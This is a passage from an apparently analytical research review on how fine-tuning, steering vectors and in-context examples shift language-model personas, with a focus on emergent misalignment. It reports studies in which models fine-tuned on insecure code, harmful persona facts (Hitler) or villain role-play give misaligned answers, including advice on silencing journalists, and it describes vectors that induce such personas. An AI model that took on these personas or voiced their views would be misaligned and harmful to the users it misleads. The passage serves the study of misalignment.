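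Results on chains of three or more facts raise doubts about the view that models work through the facts in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) recorded the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain could be read from the activations, using questions that models had answered correctly. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4 on average, and the first bridge entity only around layer 19. If the model had worked through the chain in order, the bridge entity should have become readable first.

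This may show that the model associates the question directly with its answer, as in Huang and colleagues' one-layer model. But a model doesn't necessarily use an entity at the layer where it is readable. In Ye and colleagues' small transformers, the bridge entity was readable 92% of the time during the memorisation stage, before the model could answer new two-hop questions. As the model improved, its representations of the same entity in different questions became more alike. On three-hop questions, the representations became alike early but correct answers came only gradually, so a consistent representation of the intermediate entity is necessary but not sufficient. The three-hop models also needed practice with every fact after the first.

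### Facts that a model knows but can't build on

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, show that recall is not enough to make a fact available for inference, although the experiments so far treat it as enough. They took relations that models already know, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned models on some of the places, in sentences about emblems in an invented novel. The training data never mentioned continents or the rule. They tested whether a model that learns that the emblem of Paris is a crab will say the same of Munich.

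Generalisation depended strongly on how the original model represented the continents. Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the model's activations at the name of the place. Across 70 relations, the classifier's accuracy correlated with later generalisation at 0.87 to 0.92 in all 11 models. The model's ability to recall the original answers correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. Even this correlation arose mostly because relations that models recall well also tend to be easy to read linearly. Mehri and Schütze call facts that support new learning "active" and facts that the model can only recall "inert".

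The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. If a model wrongly matches Munich with the zebra, researchers can translate that answer back to Asia and check whether Asia is among the top answers of the classifier or the original model. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors between places. For the original model's top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Most errors remain unexplained, but the fine-tuned models are closer to the classifier than to their own earlier recall.

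This supports the idea that new learning builds on stored knowledge, but it also suggests that the model doesn't need to look up "Munich is in Europe". Paris and Munich may just have similar representations, so a change that attaches "crab" to one also attaches it to the other. The classifier and the fine-tuned model both learn to sort the same places into the same groups from similar activations, so it isn't surprising that they succeed and fail together. The results are also correlational. A stronger test would be to make an inert relation easier to read and then check whether it supports new learning.

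### Is association a kind of inference?

If a model infers that Raul programs in Java because other people in his city do, it does so without accounting for why they do. One could say that this isn't reasoning, and that the same process only happens to give correct answers about French.

That seems too harsh. In Huang and colleagues' data, all the people in a group whose implication was known had the same one, and the test counted it as the right answer for the rest of the group. Someone who knew only these documents would probably make the same guess. The guess looks like a hallucination because we already know that cities don't determine programming languages. Mehri and Schütze argue more generally that useful inferences are often only probable. If a woman grew up in France and writes her books in French, a model should assume that French is her native language, even if this isn't written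 anywhere.

A careful reasoner would still treat the two cases differently. They would be less confident about Java, and would change their mind if they learned why the pattern exists. The average ranks don't measure confidence. An experiment could add documents stating that all the Java programmers in the training data work for one company, and that Raul does not. If the model still gave Java as Raul's language with the same probability, it would be associating without reasoning about causes. If the probability fell, there would be a much stronger case for calling the process inference.

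### Inductive tasks without a fact to look up

The version in which links form during training may explain the Locations task. In pretraining, the model learned both Paris's position and its food, so Paris could correspond to Alice. The model learns only distances for City 50337, just as it learns only an address for Raul, and a preference for few independent directions would fill in the food. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it resembles the offset account's claim that training gives the code name the meaning of Paris. It is less plausible that the model looks up the facts when the question arrives, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task even with the distances in the prompt.

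To explain the risk task, the account would need a link between choosing gambles and being called "risk-loving", which surely exists in ordinary text. But no single choice in the training data is a fact about the model's character, and linking facts doesn't explain how the model infers such a fact from thousands of choices.

The coin-flip result, in which Treutlein and colleagues' models inferred a coin's bias from its flips, is even harder to explain this way. No document contains the bias, and the coin's name is new, so there is no stored fact to retrieve. The weights must somehow have kept a running estimate of how often the coin landed heads, which neither one-way links nor a chain of lookups provides.

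## Whether a fixed offset and a change of belief are the same process described twice

The offset account and the belief-updating account could both be true of the same model, because the first describes a vector and the second a probability. Suppose the later layers of a network use one direction in the activations as a measure of how likely the speaker is to be malicious. Adding an offset along that direction would then raise the probability the model assigns to a malicious speaker, and both accounts would describe the same change.

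*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, develops this idea for steering vectors and examples in the prompt. The March 2026 revision combines both in one formula for the log-odds of a persona.

### One formula for prompts and steering

Let c be a persona, such as a psychopath, and let c′ be every other way of answering. As with the coins, the log-odds of c are the prior log-odds, b, plus the evidence from the examples. The researchers assume that every example fits c, and that each example c′ gets wrong lowers the log-likelihood of c′ by the same amount. The evidence would then be proportional to the number of examples, N.

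Real models learn more slowly than this. Earlier work on long prompts had found that a model's loss on the nth example falls towards its floor roughly as A/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Adding up these amounts over N examples gives

A(1 + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ [A/(1 − α)] N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α),

and the researchers use this total as the evidence. With α = 0, every example counts equally. With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence. Bayes' rule doesn't require this discount, which comes from observed learning curves.

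For steering, they assume that the log-odds depend linearly on the activations. If v is the activation vector and u is the direction that carries the persona, the log-odds are u·v plus a constant. Adding m copies of a steering vector d changes this to

u·(v + md) = u·v + m(u·d).

The added term is the same whatever the text. Writing a for u·d, we get the whole model:

log-odds of c = b + am + γN^(1−α).

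The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). (One equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make the persona less likely with every example, but the final formula is the one above.) Because am doesn't depend on the examples, the researchers describe steering as a change in the prior. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

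N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If the prior log-odds are −4 and N examples add evidence equal to the square root of N, the log-odds reach zero, and the switch occurs, at 16 examples. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds leaves only 2 for the examples to supply, so the switch occurs at 4 examples.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
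| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

The vector always adds 2 to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on how many examples the model has already read. It adds 10 percentage points with no examples, 38 points with 16 examples, and less than 2 points with 64.

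### How well the formula fits

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that chat models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The dataset for each persona has 1,000 questions that ask the model whether it would say a certain statement. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that just made "Yes" more likely would not help.

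They put between 0 and 128 answered questions in the prompt and steered the model at one layer, with varying strengths in both directions. For each combination, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts. They fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages for each persona and model. They then left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and used the rest to predict the missing results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.98 over the five personas. It was almost the same in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

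This test is easier than it sounds, although it is still impressive that four numbers account for 725 averages. The formula had already been fitted to data from the same persona, and it mostly had to predict results for steering strengths between those in that data. Many of the averages are also close to 1, because the models adopt these personas after relatively few examples, and any curve that ends up near 1 will get those right. Predicting the number of examples at which the persona takes over is harder, and the correlations there were 0.97 for Gemma and the smaller Llama and 0.91 for Qwen.

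The formula also has limits. With very strong steering, the model's answers drift towards chance even after many examples, whereas the formula predicts near-certainty. Phi-4-mini showed no clear response to steering at all. For personas that models already find likely, such as one interested in science, the correlation was 0.87. Evidence adds up smoothly only when the examples are roughly interchangeable, and Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stories in Space* that such curves are hard to model for ordinary prose because one sentence may carry far more evidence than another.

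These experiments support the view that adding a vector acts like a change in the prior, but none of them involved fine-tuning or any other change to the weights.

### What the formula would mean for fine-tuning

If fine-tuning adds a constant vector δ to the activations, the same algebra applies, and the log-odds of the persona change by u·δ. We can also work out how training would build that vector in the idealised model with two personas. There, the gradient was r − p, where p is the current probability of the malicious persona and r is its probability after a Bayesian update on the next example. If the only thing training can adjust is δ, each step is

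δ → δ + η(r − p)u,

where η is the learning rate. Every step lies along u, whatever the example. An example that favours the malicious persona lengthens δ, one that counts against it shortens δ, and one that fits both personas equally leaves it alone. The existing network fixes the direction, and the length is a running total of the evidence. In this toy model the two accounts really do describe the same process.

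Real networks only partly satisfy the assumptions. The vectors Wang and colleagues trained differed between runs, and their code-name tasks needed a vector at particular tokens.

If fine-tuning adds the same amount to the log-odds of a persona everywhere, a graph of the log-odds outside the training domain against the log-odds inside it should be a straight line with a slope of 1. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when training updates the whole model, the relation is often a straight line in probits, a scale much like log-odds. But for an unsafe persona, restricting the updates to early layers gives a steeper line than restricting them to later ones, so the slopes can't all be 1. The position of a change in the network seems to affect how far the persona spreads, and a single number for the strength of a belief leaves that out.

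### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tried to connect the formula to fine-tuning. They started from an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life made a model speak as Hitler. No single fact identifies him. For example, one question is about the speaker's birthplace, and the answer is Austria, near the German border.

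They first put such questions and answers in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B and asked for the speaker's name, birthplace, parents and year of birth. The share of answers that matched Hitler's details rose along an S-shaped curve and passed 50% with about six facts in the prompt. They also asked five unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for alignment out of 100. The average score fell from about 92 to about 53, and on a wider set of 38 questions it fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler almost as readily, but its alignment score fell much less.

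In a later paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec, which covers nine personas and thirteen models, the switch comes after three to ten facts. Harmless personas cause almost no misalignment, while harmful ones voice their typical views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. So the misalignment comes from the figure the facts describe, not from a long list of biographical questions by itself.

For the comparison with training, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler for up to five epochs, or passes through the data. They then put counter-evidence in the prompt, such as an answer that an AI has no physical form and so wears no glasses. After two epochs, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the counter-evidence restored 68% of the alignment lost in fine-tuning. After five epochs, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the counter-evidence restored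 only 14% of the lost alignment.

Berczi and colleagues interpret this as a change in the prior, and a rough calculation is consistent with that. The rate of 71% after two epochs corresponds to log-odds of 0.9, and the rate of 99% after five epochs to log-odds of 4.6. If the counter-evidence subtracts 2.85 from each, the first rate would fall to 12% and the second to 85%, which removes 83% of the persona after two epochs but only 14% after five. I chose 2.85 to match the 14% figure, and the observed recovery is in alignment, which need not change together with identity. Still, the calculation shows that the same counter-evidence can lower the rate much less when the prior is stronger.

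In the models trained for one or two epochs, the first four to eight pieces of counter-evidence made the Hitler persona more likely, although in the formula evidence against a persona can only lower its log-odds. The researchers think the question-and-answer format strengthened the persona at first because it resembled the fine-tuning data, and the content of the answers took effect only later. If so, the size of the shift from fine-tuning depends on the prompt, so a constant prior is only an approximation.

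Three other datasets are a bigger problem. In the earlier experiments, fine-tuning on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names had changed models' behavior, and the bird names had led a model to claim 38 states. Putting up to 90 examples from these datasets in the prompt had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out a persona only if pretraining data represent it widely and coherently. But fine-tuning on the bird names does bring out a nineteenth-century speaker, so the model must have some representation of one. Defenders of the formula can say that weak evidence needs more examples. With a prior of −4 and evidence of 0.3√N from N examples, for instance, the switch would come only at 178 examples. If they are right, longer prompts would eventually work.

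Comparisons on other tasks also make it hard to treat the prompt and the weights as two routes for the same evidence. GPT-3.5 identified hidden cities better after fine-tuning than from the prompt. However, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that, with the same data, models can generalise more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning. If the two methods differed only in the size of one evidence term, the same method should do better every time.

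### Repetition without new evidence

The move from 71% to 99% came from reading the same 90 facts again. Someone who has already learned that a stranger was born in Austria learns nothing from hearing it three more times. For a Bayesian, a second copy of a document has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds nothing to the log-odds. In the fine-tuned model, the last three epochs added about 3.7. (That figure is rough, because near 100% a few answers matter a lot. A rate of 98% would have made it 3.0.)

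Gradient descent counts an example again on every pass, so the offset keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

We could describe the effect of repeated training on the same examples as a belief update by a reasoner who forgets having seen them and counts them again. That description fits the numbers, but it loses the connection between belief and evidence that made the account attractive. The updated belief would depend on the number of epochs and the learning rate, which have nothing to do with who wrote the examples.

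A cleaner test would compare training on 90 facts repeated five times with training on 450 different facts used once, at the same learning rate. If both models show the persona equally strongly, its strength depends on the amount of training. If the varied facts produce a much stronger persona, the evidence has an effect beyond the amount of training, as Berglund and colleagues' results with paraphrases suggest it might.

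### Personas as role-play

A model that answers as Hitler after being given six facts about him may have inferred that the user wants an impersonation. When one reader repeated the experiment with slightly different formatting, Llama's output included a remark that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues had already seen this behavior, and they concede that personas induced by prompts are largely role-play. They expect fine-tuned personas to be deeper than role-play.

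Their follow-up, *Personascope* (2026), measures how firmly a model stays in a role and how far the role affects its behaviour. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways. Each version introduced itself as Voldemort. When the researchers asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in the prompt dropped the role and refused, while a fine-tuned version recommended finding something compromising in the journalists' past.

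A two-sentence system prompt made the persona at least as deep as fine-tuning did, so the depth of a persona doesn't depend simply on whether the weights have changed. The prompt states outright what the examples only imply. Most configurations had only eight samples per question, and the results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The fine-tuned Voldemort explained away its modern knowledge in character 94% of the time when asked a leading question, but only 55% of the time when asked an open one.

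In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They then scored false statements that a historical figure would have accepted, such as Darwin's likely belief that an invisible aether transmits light. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the statements' scores by only 0.05. In a version of the same model with emergent misalignment, the scores of false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, although this model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time.

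The small shift is compatible with the belief-updating account, because the beliefs in that account are about who is speaking. A model can be sure that it is writing as Darwin without believing in the aether, just as a novelist can. But the shift does mean that how often a persona appears in the output is weak evidence of how much has changed inside the model. The belief-dynamics formula is fitted only to the output, and by that measure the Darwin model has adopted its persona far more completely than the misaligned model has.

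If training added a fixed offset, the same vector for every statement, the activations for true and false statements would move together, and a newly trained classifier would find the same direction between them as before. In the misaligned Llama, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the old one at layer 56, whereas the two directions remained close after persona fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment had therefore done more than add a fixed offset by that layer. It may still have begun as a fixed offset at an earlier layer, since the layers in between can turn a fixed offset into one that varies between statements.

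### Whether a good fit shows belief

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning. When a model chooses between "Yes" and "No", the final step of the network always turns the difference between their scores into a probability with the logistic function, so any process that steadily raises the score of one answer will produce such a curve. The belief-dynamics model adds that steering and examples contribute separately to the score, with the evidence growing as a power of N. This regularity is real, and the mix of "Yes" and "No" answers makes it harder to explain away, but a mechanism that represents no personas could in principle produce it too.

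One candidate is an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate copying from belief on a simple task. They connected 16 words in either a ring or a 4 × 4 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B long random walks from word to word. The model had to predict a neighbour of the current word. It could do this by inferring the shape of the whole graph, or by copying a word that had followed the current one earlier in the walk.

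The researchers fitted a version of the belief-dynamics formula in which more complex graphs start with a lower prior. The grid has 24 connections and the ring 16, and the fit did give the grid the lower prior. But a random walk takes longer to cover 24 connections than 16, so a model that only copies should also learn the grid more slowly. The researchers' argument that copying would treat both graphs alike is therefore unconvincing. With only two graphs, a complexity penalty is also equivalent to giving each graph its own prior.

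When the text mixed walks from both graphs equally, the model's activations contained the shapes of both graphs in separate, perpendicular sets of directions, whereas copying should have blended them. But the paper's numerical measure, which should fall as neighbouring words move closer together, rose from 0.785 to 0.828 with more text, a change smaller than the margin of error.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the activations. Steering from the ring towards the grid recovered 45% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two, while random vectors had almost no effect. In another test, replacing the activations in one run with those from a run on the other graph made the model favour connections that had never appeared in its own text. However, those connections could have been copied from the other run's text and carried over in the inserted activations. The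 researchers conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the whole graph in parallel, which seems fair.

Better evidence for belief comes from tasks where researchers can calculate the correct probabilities. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, among other things. Each sequence came from one of three dice, and the model had to predict the next roll without being told which die it was. For each die k, the researchers averaged the activations over many long sequences and subtracted the overall average, which gave a vector θₖ. In the middle of a sequence, the activations were close to

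overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a vector for the latest roll,

where the weights β are positive and add up to 1. These weights closely followed the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the three dice. When the researchers replaced the weights with others of their choice, the model's predictions moved towards those that the new weights implied. Here, a mixture of vectors is the model's belief in a fairly strict sense, because it equals the correct probability and the model uses it.

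Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extend this to six open language models. They prompted the models with data from 40 random processes with hidden states, and used a linear method to read the correct probabilities of those states from the activations. At the best layers, this explained 83% to 99% of the variation. Intervening on the directions they had found left the predictions about as good as before, while control interventions made them much worse.

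The evidence is thinner for personas. Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B statements by one of three personas from the collection used in the belief-dynamics experiments. The weight on the right persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. The correct probability at each point is unknown, so they call this evidence qualitative.

These studies also differ from the belief-dynamics model on what the vectors measure. Activations are linear in the probability in the dice model, but linear in the log-odds in the belief-dynamics model. A push that raises a persona from about 2% to 12% would also raise it from 50% to 60% if activations encode probability, or to about 88% if they encode log-odds. The steering results favour log-odds for personas, but the studies used different models, tasks and layers, and the two scales are hard to tell apart near 50%. Until someone tests both scales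 in one model, it is unclear which quantity a fixed offset would change.

After training on many different dice, the transformers also had a second way of predicting, which handled a new die by tracking how often each number had come up. The directions that carried these frequencies were almost perpendicular to the vectors for the familiar dice. Removing the directions for the familiar dice badly damaged predictions for those dice but hardly affected predictions for new ones. Choosing among known possibilities and learning a new one can therefore be separate processes in the same network, and a shift in belief over known personas describes only the choice among known possibilities.

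### Whether a simple mechanism rules out inference

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues follow the neuroscientist David Marr in distinguishing levels of description. We can describe a system by the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, or the parts that carry it out. For a turnstile with a mechanical counter, we can say that 40 people have passed through or that a wheel has turned by four notches, and both can be true. In the same way, "the model thinks its speaker is malicious" and "layer 22 adds this vector" could both be correct.

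An experimenter can add a vector to a model and produce the behaviour that goes with a belief, even though no evidence led to it. Fine-tuning could produce the same vector, so even a perfect description of the vector can't establish whether fine-tuning updated a belief. To show that it did, researchers have to show that the offset depends on the training data in the way a belief should depend on evidence.

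The same distinction helps with a dispute over the word "reasoning". Some readers of *Connecting the Dots* thought the word wasn't needed to explain the results. They argue, roughly, that GPT-3.5 can already represent a function like "subtract 176" before fine-tuning. At first, the function's unfamiliar name activates this concept and countless others very slightly. Each of many thousands of gradient steps then strengthens the link from the name to the concept that gives the right outputs, until the name activates that concept strongly. The model can then define the function in Python using abilities it learned in pretraining. These readers conclude that training has built one link, and that if this is reasoning, then a model reasons every time it produces a word.

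Wang and colleagues' vectors strengthen this argument by showing how little a model may have to add. But the argument is about the result of training, and the inference may have happened during training. A statistician who fits a line to a thousand points ends up with only a slope and an intercept, but still infers them from the data. Similarly, a vector that stands for Paris may be simple, but finding it takes the whole set of distances.

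The critics can accept this and still object that the optimiser produced the conclusion. Gradient descent doesn't represent cities, and the network never considered Madrid and rejected it in favour of Paris. I think they are right. Fine-tuning on Locations still counts as "inference" in the statistician's sense, which covers any procedure that reliably gets from data to a conclusion the data support. But "reasoning" usually suggests intermediate steps that the reasoner could use again elsewhere, and these experiments don't show any. Evans's definition avoids the problem, perhaps by design, because it concerns what the conclusion requires and leaves open how the model reached it.

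The single-link explanation may also be too simple. If a model used one concept for everything it does with a function, then a model that applies the function well should also define it well. In an informal check, one of Treutlein's co-authors found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well the models handled inputs outside the training range and how well they defined the function. One model that had learned to multiply by 1.75 was accurate within the training range, but its definitions included multiplying by 2, by 2.8 and by 3.5. This is hard to reconcile with either a clean link to "multiply by 1.75" or a settled belief about which function it is.

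Whether we call the process a fixed offset or a change of belief matters more if conclusions can build on each other. A model that has inferred a concept from one set of hints might use that concept to interpret the next set. It could then reach conclusions far beyond anything in its data, even if each step were as simple as adding a vector. Balesni and colleagues' models failed at a small version of this, since they could not combine two newly learned facts without writing out the step between them. Nobody seems to have tested this with inferred concepts, for example by teaching a model where City 50337 is and then describing a second unknown city only by its distance from the first.

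## Whether training selects a persona the model already had

Both the offset account and the belief-updating account assume that fine-tuning strengthens something the original model already contains. In emergent misalignment, that would be a persona, such as a reckless or malicious adviser, which the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Researchers have looked for this persona in models before any harmful fine-tuning, and have tried removing and adding it. They found good evidence that it exists, but this doesn't establish why training on a narrow task changes the model's behavior more broadly.

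*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, compares two explanations for the breadth of emergent misalignment. In the belief-updating account, the model treats the training data as evidence about their author. In the other, the breadth is a by-product of optimisation and involves no inference about an author.

Nadaf argues that the explanations make different predictions. If the data act as evidence, the link between bad data and broad misalignment should exist before training starts. Blocking the model's representation of the author should then stop the misalignment from spreading, and a fixed amount of bad data should do more harm when it covers several subjects. If the broad misalignment is a by-product, the link should form during training, so removing any particular set of directions might not prevent it, and spreading the same amount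 of data over several subjects should weaken the effect.

### Why a general change may be easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) give a stronger version of the by-product explanation. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, they argue that models become broadly misaligned because a general solution is easier to learn than one confined to the training domain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) write in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo's team showed this with measures of efficiency and stability. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt summarise the team's view as broad misalignment being the solution with the lower loss.

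A toy model shows how this could happen without any inference about an author. Suppose that training on medical questions can adjust a general trait g, which affects every topic, and a habit s, which affects only medicine. The tendency to give bad medical advice is kg + s, where k measures how strongly the model's existing circuits respond to the trait. The tendency to give bad advice on anything else is kg. Training has to raise kg + s from 0 to 1. If g and s both start at zero, gradient descent moves g k times as fast as s, and training ends with

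kg = k²/(k² + 1).

Half of the lesson carries over to other topics if k is 1, and 90% does if k is 3. The lesson therefore spreads most when the original model already has a strong general trait, even though the toy model contains no beliefs about anyone. So finding a persona in the original model is compatible with both explanations.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether different learning-rate schedules could make training settle on a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised the rate after it had fallen. No run that fitted the training data at least as well was much better aligned on other questions. This supports the idea that the general solution is easier to find, though there may be a narrow solution that these schedules don't reach.

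They also studied why fine-tuning affects some questions more than others. A question's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the later answers were. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations on test questions and training prompts in similar directions. At the last token, the shifts were more similar when the test and training activations had overlapped more before fine-tuning. One would expect this if the change spreads through shared representations, but a new belief about the author should also affect questions that look nothing like the training data.

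### Finding a persona before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model. The model first wrote a reply under a neutral system prompt. It then processed the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words of the reply were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged this difference over the reply, repeated the procedure with other descriptions, and kept the four main directions among the resulting vectors. This gave a separate four-dimensional subspace for each of code, medicine, finance and sport.

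The overlap between two of these subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 if they coincide. For random subspaces it averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, because the model's activations have 5,120 dimensions. The mean overlap between the four domains was 0.513, 657 times the random value.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because any instruction that works in a similar way across domains will produce directions that overlap more than random ones do. When Nadaf used instructions about writing style instead, the domains overlapped even more, at 0.801. A more informative result is that the directions shared by the persona subspaces had an overlap of only 0.182 with those shared by the style subspaces. The model seems to represent recklessness in a way that carries over from code to medicine and is mostly separate from style.

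Since Nadaf started from a chat model, the persona could come from pretraining or from the later training that taught the model to avoid such behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt found a related direction already readable in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, so at least part of the persona seems to come from pretraining.

### The first step of training

Nadaf next tested whether the very first step of fine-tuning favours broad misalignment. For a question unrelated to the training data, let the margin M be the log probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. If ∇M is the gradient of the margin and u is the direction of the first step, then

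R = ∇M · u

is the rate at which the margin grows along that step. The optimiser, Adam, changes every weight by the same amount in its first step, up or down, so u is a long list of +1s and −1s.

The experiment compared insecure code with the same code written for a security class. If the evidence explanation is right, R should be larger for the insecure version, because the class gives a harmless reason for the flaws. R was larger for 69% of the 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the amount common to both versions. R also predicted how far the margin would move over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but mostly because some questions are easier to shift than others, whatever the data.

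Other comparisons fit the evidence explanation badly. A first training step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed more towards misaligned answers (cosine 0.023) than a first step on insecure code did (0.019), though harmless chat is surely not better evidence of malice. The cosine was higher still, at 0.032, for insecure code whose replies no longer matched the requests. Most of the initial push must therefore have another cause, which Nadaf leaves unexplained.

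The model's actual answers did not separate the two datasets in the expected way either. A separate judge model rated between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers misaligned after the model was trained on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after it was trained on the version for a class. This comparison first suggested that models respond to an author's intent, but here the order was reversed. The reversal may not mean much at such low rates, but the case for intent then depends on a small difference in the first step.

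### Removing the persona and adding it

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while subtracting, on every forward pass, the part of the activations that lay in the subspace. With this intervention, 0.0% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without it. When Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size instead, 27.5% were misaligned.

Adding the persona vector to the original model had the opposite effect. As the vector became stronger, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. So the original model could already give broadly misaligned answers without learning anything from bad data.

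The removal experiment is harder to interpret because it also eliminated the behaviour the model was being trained on. Nadaf's measure of bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice in one domain has nothing to generalise, so the 0.0% doesn't show that the subspace carries the behaviour from one topic to another. Both results also come from the same alignment ratings, so they aren't fully independent. Nadaf allows that the removal may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. The random subspace may also have carried much less of the model's activity, which would make removing it a milder intervention.

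Drake and Eberstadt came closer to separating the two effects. They removed a single persona direction from Qwen2.5-32B while fine-tuning it on insecure code, then restored it for testing. Of the coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code at a similar rate, 8.0% compared with 10.4%. This is better evidence that the persona spreads the effect of fine-tuning to other topics, although the reduction is partial and comes from one training run.

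Misaligned answers may not all depend on the persona. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a model that had already been fine-tuned, misalignment fell by only 36%. Either the remaining misalignment didn't depend on the subspace, or removing it after fine-tuning was less effective than intervening earlier. Nadaf also prevented the trained weight matrices from changing along the subspace, but misalignment was 26.6% with this restriction and 26.7% without it. If a layer wrote the persona's direction straight into the residual stream, as in the simplest version of the offset account, the restriction should have reduced misalignment. The trained layers may instead write other directions, which later layers convert into the persona.

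### Bad data on four subjects

Someone who gives bad advice in one field may just be ignorant of it, but someone who gives bad advice in four fields is more likely to be reckless or malicious. To test whether models generalise in this way, Nadaf kept the training data at 230,447 tokens and varied the number of fields it covered.

Training on bad data about four subjects raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Adding together four adapters trained on one subject each raised it by 115.6, and training on harmless data about four subjects raised it by 115.2. The bad mixture therefore had an extra effect of about 13 nats, well short of the 44-nat threshold Nadaf had set beforehand. Aligned answers had also become more probable, and once this was taken into account, the bad mixture did 9.2 nats worse than the combined adapters.

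The four-subject mixture produced misalignment in 26.9% of judged answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for the single subjects. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Code and finance together produced 41.0%. The harmless mixture produced 1.0%, so the misalignment depended on bad data and not just on variety.

Even a clear benefit from variety would not have ruled out the by-product explanation. In the toy model with k = 1, training on four subjects adjusts four separate habits but only one general trait. Gradient descent then raises the general part from 1/2 to 4/5, because it is the only part that helps with every subject. (The toy model leaves out the interference that occurs when researchers add real adapters together.)

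### The shape of the loss

In what Nadaf calls the strongest form of the evidence explanation, the loss is flat in the direction of the persona, so the model can move that way with almost no increase in loss. Near a minimum, loss normally grows with the square of the distance from it, but along a flat direction it grows with a higher power, such as the fourth. Nadaf measured an exponent of 2.001 along the persona directions and 2.002 along random ones. The same method correctly gave an exponent of 4.00 in an artificial example, so it should have detected a flat direction.

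The loss had about seven times as much curvature along the persona directions as along random ones. In the toy model, the curvature along g is k² times the curvature along s, and a large k makes the lesson spread. High curvature therefore fits the by-product explanation quite well. But Nadaf took these directions from the weight changes of models that were already misaligned, which may partly explain the high curvature.

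Nadaf concludes that the results together favour the evidence explanation, on top of a large drift unrelated to intent. It seems safer to conclude only that the chat model already had a representation that can produce broad misalignment, since only the small difference in the first step links the use of that representation to what the data imply about their author. The results also come from one researcher and one 14B model, in which insecure code causes little misalignment.

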